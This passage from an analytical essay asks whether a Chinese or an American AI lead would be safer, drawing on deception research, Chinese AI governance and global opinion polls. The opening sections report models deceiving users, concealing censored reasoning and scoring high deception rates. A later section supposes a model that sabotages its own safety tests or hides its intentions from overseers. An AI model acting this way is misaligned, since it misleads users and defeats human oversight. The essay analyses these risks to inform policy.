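Other research makes this plausible. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then sometimes gave malicious advice or acted deceptively on unrelated subjects. An audit of DeepSeek also found that sensitive political material often appeared in the model's reasoning but was missing or changed in its final answer, which looks a lot like concealment.

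The available comparisons do not show that Chinese models are more deceptive than American ones. In a 2026 comparison of open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5 had the lowest deception rate, at 14.5 percent. The only American models tested, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, had rates of 47 and 59 percent. But these were fairly small models released months before GLM-5, so their scores are weak evidence about the strongest American models. The comparison also covered only one set of situations, and a different set might produce a different ranking.

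A model that seldom deceives might still be good at it. Researchers tested this skill in LieCraft, a game in which players have hidden roles. Claude 3.7 was the best deceiver, followed by GPT-4o and then Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, the best of the Chinese models. All three are now old, and the ranking may only reflect that more capable models play most games better. Concordia AI's 2025 tests suggest that dishonesty is common in models everywhere. Only four of the models it tested scored above 80 for honesty, and 30 percent scored below 50.

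Comparing Chinese and American models cannot settle whether training a model to censor makes it lie about other subjects, because models such as GLM-5 and gpt-oss differ in far more than censorship. A better experiment would start with two copies of the same model and train only one to censor. A rough version of this pair already exists. In 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a copy of DeepSeek's R1 after training out much of its censorship. If the original R1 lied more than Perplexity's copy about subjects unrelated to China, the concern would look much more serious.

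How a model censors also matters. DeepSeek sometimes responds that a question about Tiananmen is outside its scope, much as an American model refuses to explain how to make methamphetamine. In both cases the model withholds information it has, but the user can see the refusal. Training a model to state falsehoods confidently seems more likely to teach it to lie than training it to refuse.

### Whether the party would stop a dangerous AI sooner

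The CCP's desire for control might lead it to stop a dangerous AI sooner than Washington would. Victor Shih, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, discussed on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast how the party might supervise advanced AI, with officials in companies and government agencies watching for signs of trouble. His account supports MattJ's suggestion on LessWrong that autocrats would restrict an AI that could become an opponent.

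The party has committees inside large companies and can shut down a project without worrying about a lawsuit. But its leaders would also have to believe that the AI was dangerous, learn about the problem in time, and fear the AI more than falling behind the United States.

Chinese officials treat loss of control as a serious subject. In September 2026, a national standards committee under the internet regulator published the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The framework says that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself, and that people should watch whether its progress will outrun human control. But it also calls promoting innovation the first priority. In November 2025, a think tank under the industry ministry ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority, according to *AI Safety in China #24*. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*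 (2026) found that Chinese policymakers largely regarded AI as powerful but governable.

People who think they can govern a technology may regulate it carefully and still see no reason to stop developing it. When Amodei proposed a worldwide slowdown of frontier AI that September, China's foreign ministry called the idea "fearmongering", according to Lee's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026). An analyst quoted in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) thought Beijing would reject any pause designed by American companies because it sees AI as a matter of sovereignty. So the party's desire for power, which might lead it to stop a rogue AI, also makes it unwilling to fall further behind.

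Later that month Xi Jinping visited Washington and said "AI must be kept under human control". Lee reports that the two governments agreed to hold talks on superintelligence and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but neither agreed to slow down. Trump wrote before the talks that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and he has called efforts to constrain it a "sick conspiracy". Judging only by their public statements, Xi sounds more worried than Trump about losing control.

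However, in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch, citing national security, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic's earlier Mythos model had found thousands of unknown software flaws, so officials had an obvious reason to worry. The order is evidence that an American government can act fast against a danger it recognises. But a model's ability to find software flaws is easier to recognise than hidden aims, and the order did not stop Anthropic from developing more powerful models.

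China's leaders might learn about a problem too late. During the SARS epidemic in 2003, officials hid the number of cases in Beijing until Jiang Yanyong, a retired army surgeon, went public. The government then sacked the health minister and the city's mayor and brought the outbreak under control within months. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about a new illness. About three weeks later, the government locked down the city of 11 million people. In both cases the party acted forcefully once its leaders were convinced, but its own officials had delayed the warning. A delay of three weeks might be too long if an AI could improve itself quickly.

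A similar problem could arise in an AI company, where a party official might not report a dangerous model because doing so may delay a project that superiors want finished. Officials may also miss the danger themselves. They know how to spot a chatbot that criticises Xi, but a model that praised him while sabotaging its own safety tests might look loyal to them.

The Chinese government tests models, but outsiders learn little from the results. *ChinAI #351*, an issue of a newsletter on Chinese AI, reports that the same industry-ministry think tank found high risks in several Chinese models but left the models' names out of most of the results it published. A foreign hospital, for example, could not use those results to avoid a dangerous model.

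A California law passed in 2025 protects people at frontier AI companies who report catastrophic risks, but they still face pressure. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised Meta for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from disparaging the company.

China would probably have the advantage if the danger grew slowly and its leaders could see it, because they could stop every Chinese company at once. The United States would have the advantage if a company was hiding the danger, because the news would be more likely to get out. Neither advantage would help much against an AI that could hide its intentions from everyone. Other countries are not part of the incident channel between Washington and Beijing, so they would depend on a leak or a warning from one of the two governments.

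## Which power people in other countries trust and fear

In most of the third countries polled in 2026, more people liked China than liked the United States. Popularity doesn't necessarily make a country safe, but people may notice things about a foreign power that lists of wars and sanctions leave out. A country that leads in AI but still needs willing partners will also find them more easily where the public likes it.

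### How China overtook the United States

*People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (Schulman, Silver and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 42,151 adults in 36 countries by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Between February 8 and May 13, 2026, interviewers asked people whether their opinion of China and of the United States was very or somewhat favourable, or somewhat or very unfavourable. People viewed China more favourably in 25 countries and the United States more favourably in six: India, Israel, Japan, the Philippines, Poland and South Korea. In the other five, they viewed the two about equally.

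Pew has asked the same questions in 20 of these countries every year since 2023. The figures below are medians, which means that half the countries scored higher and half lower:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable opinion of the United States | 58% | 54% | 48% | 36% |
| Favourable opinion of China | 32% | 33% | 38% | 46% |
| Confidence in the US president on world affairs | 54% | 47% | 32% | 21% |
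| Confidence in Xi Jinping on world affairs | 19% | 19% | 25% | 31% |

In three years, an American lead of 26 points became a Chinese lead of 10. About three fifths of that swing came from falling American ratings and the rest from China's gains. In a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, *China Now Outranks the United States in Global Favorability*, Huang also attributes the change more to American decline than to Chinese success.

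Gallup, another American pollster, found the same order with a different question. In 2025 it asked people in more than 130 countries whether they approved of each country's leadership. *China Edges Past U.S. in Global Approval Ratings*, by Ray, Vigers and Ritter, reports a median approval of 36 percent for China and 31 percent for the United States. Approval of the United States had fallen eight points in a year. The steepest falls were mostly among its allies, and the largest was 39 points in Germany.

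The Democracy Perception Index, which the polling firm Nira Data produces with the Denmark-based Alliance of Democracies Foundation, found a larger gap. The index gives each country a net rating from −100 to +100 percent. Cyprus Mail's *Global perceptions of US fall below Russia under Trump, survey finds* (2026) reports that 46,600 people in 85 countries rated the powers between March 19 and April 21. The United States scored −16 percent, down from +22 two years earlier, while China scored +7 and Russia −11.

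Timing may explain part of the difference. Gallup finished its interviews before the war with Iran began, while Nira Data started about three weeks after the first air strikes. But American ratings were falling before the war, so it cannot explain the whole decline.

China's lead in these surveys doesn't mean that most people admire it. In 45 percent of the countries Gallup covered, more people disapproved than approved of each power. In Pew's survey, only 27 percent of Swedes had a favourable opinion of China, which was still more than the 19 percent who liked the United States. By Gallup's measure, 30 percent of countries had no clear preference between the two, and another 40 percent had only a weak one.

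Counting countries also gives Singapore as much weight as India. Roughly 1.8 billion people live in the six countries that preferred the United States in Pew's survey, about 1.5 billion of them in India. About 1.9 billion live in the 25 that preferred China. China is more popular in most of these countries, but that does not mean most of their people prefer it. Even in India, only 45 percent liked the United States and 23 percent liked China.

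### Interference and personal freedom

Pew asked more detailed questions in 17 middle-income countries, from Argentina to Turkey. China did better on all four:

| Median across 17 middle-income countries | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Interferes in other countries' affairs a great deal or a fair amount | 75% | 45% |
| Is a somewhat or very reliable partner | 49% | 69% |
| Contributes to world peace and stability | 40% | 58% |
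| Takes the interests of countries like theirs into account | 42% | 57% |

*Views of China and Xi Are Improving Globally*, Pew's companion report (Silver, Schulman and colleagues, 2026), found that in each of the 17 countries, at least as many people accused the United States of interfering as accused China. Many Americans share some of these complaints. Pew Research Center's *Most Americans now say U.S. foreign policy ignores the interests of other countries* surveyed 3,507 American adults in March, and 53 percent said that their country gives other countries' interests little or no consideration, up from 27 percent in 2023.

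The answers about interference fit the historical record, since the United States has intervened abroad far more often than China. This makes them weak as separate evidence. If a Colombian says that America interferes because she knows about the raid on Caracas, anyone who has already counted the raid against the United States would count it twice by including her answer. Her opinion adds more if it comes from something the datasets miss, such as how an embassy or a mining company treats people in her town.

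People can also object to a country's interference without disliking the country. In Kenya, 63 percent say that China interferes in other countries, yet 88 percent call it a reliable partner. Most Kenyans view both powers favourably (76 percent for China and 63 percent for the United States), so they may see little reason to choose between them.

The United States still rates better than China on respecting its own people's personal freedoms. Across Pew's 36 countries, a median of 39 percent say the American government does this, and 26 percent say the Chinese government does. In most of the rich countries where Pew also asked this in 2021, the American advantage has shrunk a great deal, mainly because opinions of the United States have worsened. Among Swedes, for example, the American figure fell from 61 to 27 percent, while the Chinese figure rose from 3 to 6. In Germany, the American figure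 fell from 62 to 34 percent, and the Chinese figure barely moved.

In some countries, China now rates higher than the United States even on respect for its own people's freedoms. Among Mexicans, 35 percent think the Chinese government respects these freedoms and 20 percent think the American government does. Mexicans may know a lot about the United States from relatives who live there, some of whom have reason to fear immigration agents. They are less likely to hear about repression in Xinjiang from someone they know.

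Other answers suggest that people who like a country give it credit for things they know little about. In Pakistan and Bangladesh, both mostly Muslim countries, about 70% of people or more say that the Chinese government respects its people's freedoms, even though it has put perhaps a million Muslims in camps. They may not have heard about the camps, may not believe the reports, or may be answering according to whether they see China as a friend. Foreign opinion is therefore a poor guide to how a government treats its own citizens, and evidence from leaked documents and former detainees deserves much more weight.

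### Neighbours and distant countries

Opinions of China vary most in Asia, where people in some countries fear it and people in others see it as their main protector. These are the shares with a favourable opinion of each power in Pew's survey:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 50% | 11% |
| India | 45% | 23% |
| South Korea | 45% | 28% |
| Philippines | 56% | 40% |
| Indonesia | 29% | 72% |
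| Pakistan | 15% | 90% |
| Nigeria | 63% | 78% |
| Germany | 27% | 33% |
| Canada | 33% | 44% |
| Mexico | 40% | 59% |

When Pew asked people to name the greatest threat to their country, 76 percent of Filipinos named China. So did 53 percent of Japanese and 52 percent of Australians in 2025. In Indonesia, Thailand, Bangladesh, Sri Lanka and Pakistan, about one person in ten or fewer named China, and the United States often ranked higher. A majority of Canadians named the United States in Pew Research Center's *Who do people think is their country's greatest threat?* (2025).

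This is roughly what realists would expect, since they think great powers mostly bully the countries near them. Recent changes in opinion also fit this pattern. More people in Kenya and South Africa now say that China contributes to world peace, while fewer do in Thailand, Indonesia and the Philippines. The share of Thais concerned about China's territorial disputes with its neighbours rose from 38 percent in 2024 to 52 percent in 2026.

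But distance explains only part of the pattern. Pakistan borders China, yet Pakistanis like China more than people in any other surveyed country do, probably because they fear India most and China helps arm Pakistan against it. Malaysia disputes part of the South China Sea with Beijing, yet 75 percent of Malaysians have a favourable opinion of China. Canada was just as close to the United States in 2023, when 57 percent of Canadians liked the United States and 14 percent liked China. People seem to react more to what a neighbour does or threatens to do than to how close it is.

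People in richer countries also generally think worse of China. The correlation between income per person and favourable opinions is −0.50, which suggests that income accounts statistically for about a quarter of the variation in opinion between countries. Singapore, the richest country in the survey, is a large exception, with 73 percent of people viewing China favourably. Income may not be the cause, since most of the rich countries are American allies and many of the poorer ones borrow from China.

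Pew's methods could distort this comparison, because Pew interviews people face to face in most middle-income countries and mainly by phone or online in rich ones. Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) allows a rough check, because Pew used both phone and face-to-face interviews in Hungary and Poland in 2024. In Hungary, 44 percent had a favourable opinion of China by phone and 35 percent did face to face. In Poland, the figures were 26 and 18 percent. If people elsewhere respond in the same way, China looks less popular in middle-income countries than it would in phone interviews, and the real gap between rich and middle-income countries may be wider than Pew's figures show.

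Distant countries also care less about the people who live next to China. Respondents to the Democracy Perception Index were asked which side they agreed with in several disputes. *Global democracy perception of US collapses* (Aris, 2026) reports that 41 countries leaned towards Taiwan and 38 towards China, while 38 percent of respondents worldwide said they did not know. In the dispute over Greenland, 85 of 98 countries sided with Greenland and Denmark against the United States. If Taiwan had to rely on foreign opinion to restrain a Chinese hegemon, it would have far less support than Greenland has against an American one.

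### Who people call the biggest threat

The Democracy Perception Index also asked which country is the biggest threat to the world, and news reports of the results seem to conflict. Cyprus Mail wrote that respondents named the United States third most often, after Russia and Israel. Geopolitical Economy Report, which is very hostile to American foreign policy, reported in *Major study shows world sees USA as biggest threat, and prefers China* that the United States came first in 65 of 84 countries. Russia came first in ten, Israel in seven, and China only in Japan.

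Both can be true, because one ranking can count answers and the other can count countries. An example with invented numbers shows how:

| Share naming each country | United States | Russia | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|
| In each of 65 countries | 22% | 20% | 20% |
| In each of ten countries, mostly in Europe | 10% | 60% | 5% |
| In each of seven countries in the Middle East and North Africa | 15% | 5% | 60% |
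| Average of all 82 | 20% | 24% | 22% |

In this example, the United States is narrowly the most feared country in most of the world but ranks third overall, because fear of Russia or Israel is concentrated in a few countries. The real shares may differ, and neither article explains how the two rankings fit together. If this explanation is right, "first in 65 countries" overstates how many people see the United States as the main danger, while "third" understates how widespread that view is.

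The sample for this question was also small, with 23,968 respondents, or about 285 per country. With so few, chance could easily produce a gap of up to about seven points, so a country where 22 percent name the United States and 20 percent name Russia is too close to call. Some of the 65 first places may therefore be ties.

Surveys of fewer countries usually find more fear of Russia. Kekst CNC's *Munich Security Index 2026* (2026) surveyed about 1,000 people in each of the G7 countries, Brazil, India, China and South Africa. People in every country saw the United States as more threatening than a year earlier, but they still rated Russia a considerably greater threat everywhere except China and India. Russia was also the country most often chosen as a threat in YouGov's *How people in seven countries see the US, power, threats and alliances*, a June 2026 survey of Australia, Canada, the United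 States and four European countries.

A country can also look like a protector to some people and a threat to others. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 24 countries outside the United States to name their country's most important ally and greatest threat, without giving them a list. The United States was the most common answer for ally in 12 countries and for threat in six. An American AI lead would probably divide opinion similarly, at least at first.

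### Trust in American and Chinese AI

Few surveys cover AI itself. In June 2026 the London consultancy Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, not including China. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports that clear majorities in 11 of them thought China was ahead of the United States in AI capability and innovation. But Flanders-China's *China’s AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* puts the share in Canada, Britain and France at 40 percent or more, so in some countries this was probably the most common answer but not a majority.

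Americans are no better informed. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race*, a survey of 3,488 adults in late June, 36 percent said China was more advanced in developing AI and only 12 percent said the United States was. Another 18 percent thought the two were level, and a third were not sure.

American companies lead by several months on tests of the best released models, so people who think China is ahead are mistaken by that measure. They may be thinking of robots, electric cars or the cheap Chinese models that they can download. Many of them don't seem to treat a Chinese lead as an emergency. Only 43 percent of Americans call it extremely or very important that their country lead the world in AI. But if people are picturing better chatbots, their answers may not show how they would feel about a country that can disarm its rivals.

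People can believe that China has the best AI without trusting it. Public First's respondents trusted models from their own country most, then Japanese models, followed closely by American ones. Chinese models attracted both strong trust and strong distrust. Outside the United States, 19 percent of respondents said they did not trust American models, but most of those people used ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini anyway. Trust in a product may therefore have little effect on whether people come to depend on it.

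For *How People Around the World View AI*, Pew Research Center surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025, along with 3,605 Americans in March. It asked whether they trusted various governments to regulate the use of AI effectively. A median of 53 percent trusted the European Union, 37 percent the United States and 27 percent China. Most people also trusted their own country, though the share ranged from 89 percent in India to 22 percent in Greece.

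Even in countries outside the EU, a median of 48 percent trusted the EU to regulate AI, well above the figures for the United States and China. Many people would apparently rather have someone other than the two leading powers write the rules. The EU may also seem easier to trust because it has strict AI laws and, with no company at the frontier, less power to abuse.

The ten-point American advantage over China may not have lasted. Pew found that people who like a country are generally more willing to trust it with AI. In Indonesia and South Africa, where people already preferred China, more people trusted China than the United States to regulate AI. Opinion has since moved towards China in many of the other countries. Younger adults trusted China more than older adults did in 19 of the 25 countries. If Pew repeated the survey now, it might well find that people trust the two countries about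 equally.

### How far these opinions can be trusted

People's opinions of a country largely depend on who governs it at the time. Opinions of the United States have shifted with its presidents, while its constitution, army and currency have stayed much the same. Gallup's median approval of American leadership reached 49 percent in 2009, Barack Obama's first year as president, and fell to 30 percent in Donald Trump's first year. Huang points out that a change of president in 2021 restored America's image the last time it collapsed.

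The weight the latest surveys deserve therefore depends on when an AI lead becomes decisive. If that happens before January 2029, they are the relevant ones, because they reflect opinions of the present American government, and they favour China. If it takes twenty years, the long record is a better guide. Before 2025, China had rated higher than the United States in Gallup's surveys only twice in almost two decades, once under George W. Bush and once in Trump's first term.

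Close results can also change from one year to the next. The ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore asks officials, academics, business people and other professionals in Southeast Asia which power they would choose if they had to. Huang reports that China won in 2024, the United States in 2025 and China again in 2026, never with more than 52.3 percent. Results also depend on what a survey asks. In Pew's survey, 31 percent of Australians had a favourable opinion of China and 24 percent had a favourable opinion of the United States. But Lowy Institute's *Trust in China* reports that 28 percent trusted China to act responsibly in the world, compared with 31 percent for the United States.

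People also form opinions of distant countries from the news and from politics at home. In Brazil, 58 percent of people on the right like the United States, compared with 30 percent on the left, although both groups are judging the same foreign policy. A government that controls the news can shape opinion much more. Aris quotes the Democracy Perception Index's warning that in countries with restricted media, "citizens may still report positive views" of how their institutions work.

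People in some places cannot answer polls freely. Gallup lists Hong Kong among the places that lean most strongly towards China, but since 2020 people there have faced prison for some kinds of criticism of Beijing. People in mainland China rate their own political system highly in the Democracy Perception Index. The commentator Arnaud Bertrand, whom Aris quotes, argues that fear cannot explain this, because Russians, Belarusians and Kazakhs also live under authoritarian governments and give theirs negative scores. His point is reasonable, but people may be more afraid in some of these countries than in others, and people can sincerely approve of a government because they have never heard the case against it.

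There is also direct evidence that Chinese respondents hide their views. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick tested this with list experiments in a 2024 article in The China Quarterly. One group sees a list of harmless statements, and another sees the same list plus a sensitive one, such as support for the Communist Party. People report only how many statements they agree with, so nobody can tell what any one person thinks, but the difference between the groups' averages gives the share who agree with the sensitive statement. When asked directly, more than 90 percent of respondents said they supported the party, but the list experiments yielded an estimate of 50 to 70 percent. That is still a majority, but at least tens of millions of people appear to be hiding their opposition. Ordinary polls therefore can't show whether Chinese citizens would want their government to have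 a decisive AI advantage.

Pollsters have asked about dependence on a foreign power today, which is the closest they have come to asking about a hegemon with superintelligence. The Democracy Perception Index asked people in 97 countries whether the United States should have military bases in their country, and in 86 of those countries more people said no than yes. Over three quarters of Public First's respondents said it was important to keep their data inside their own country. These answers suggest that many people would object to living under either power's AI, even if they like the country that built it.

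A better survey would ask separately about a modest lead in AI and a decisive advantage, and would let people choose neither country. The answers might be quite different, because the 88 percent of Kenyans who call China a reliable partner do so while Kenya can still turn to the United States, which might not be possible if China had a decisive advantage.
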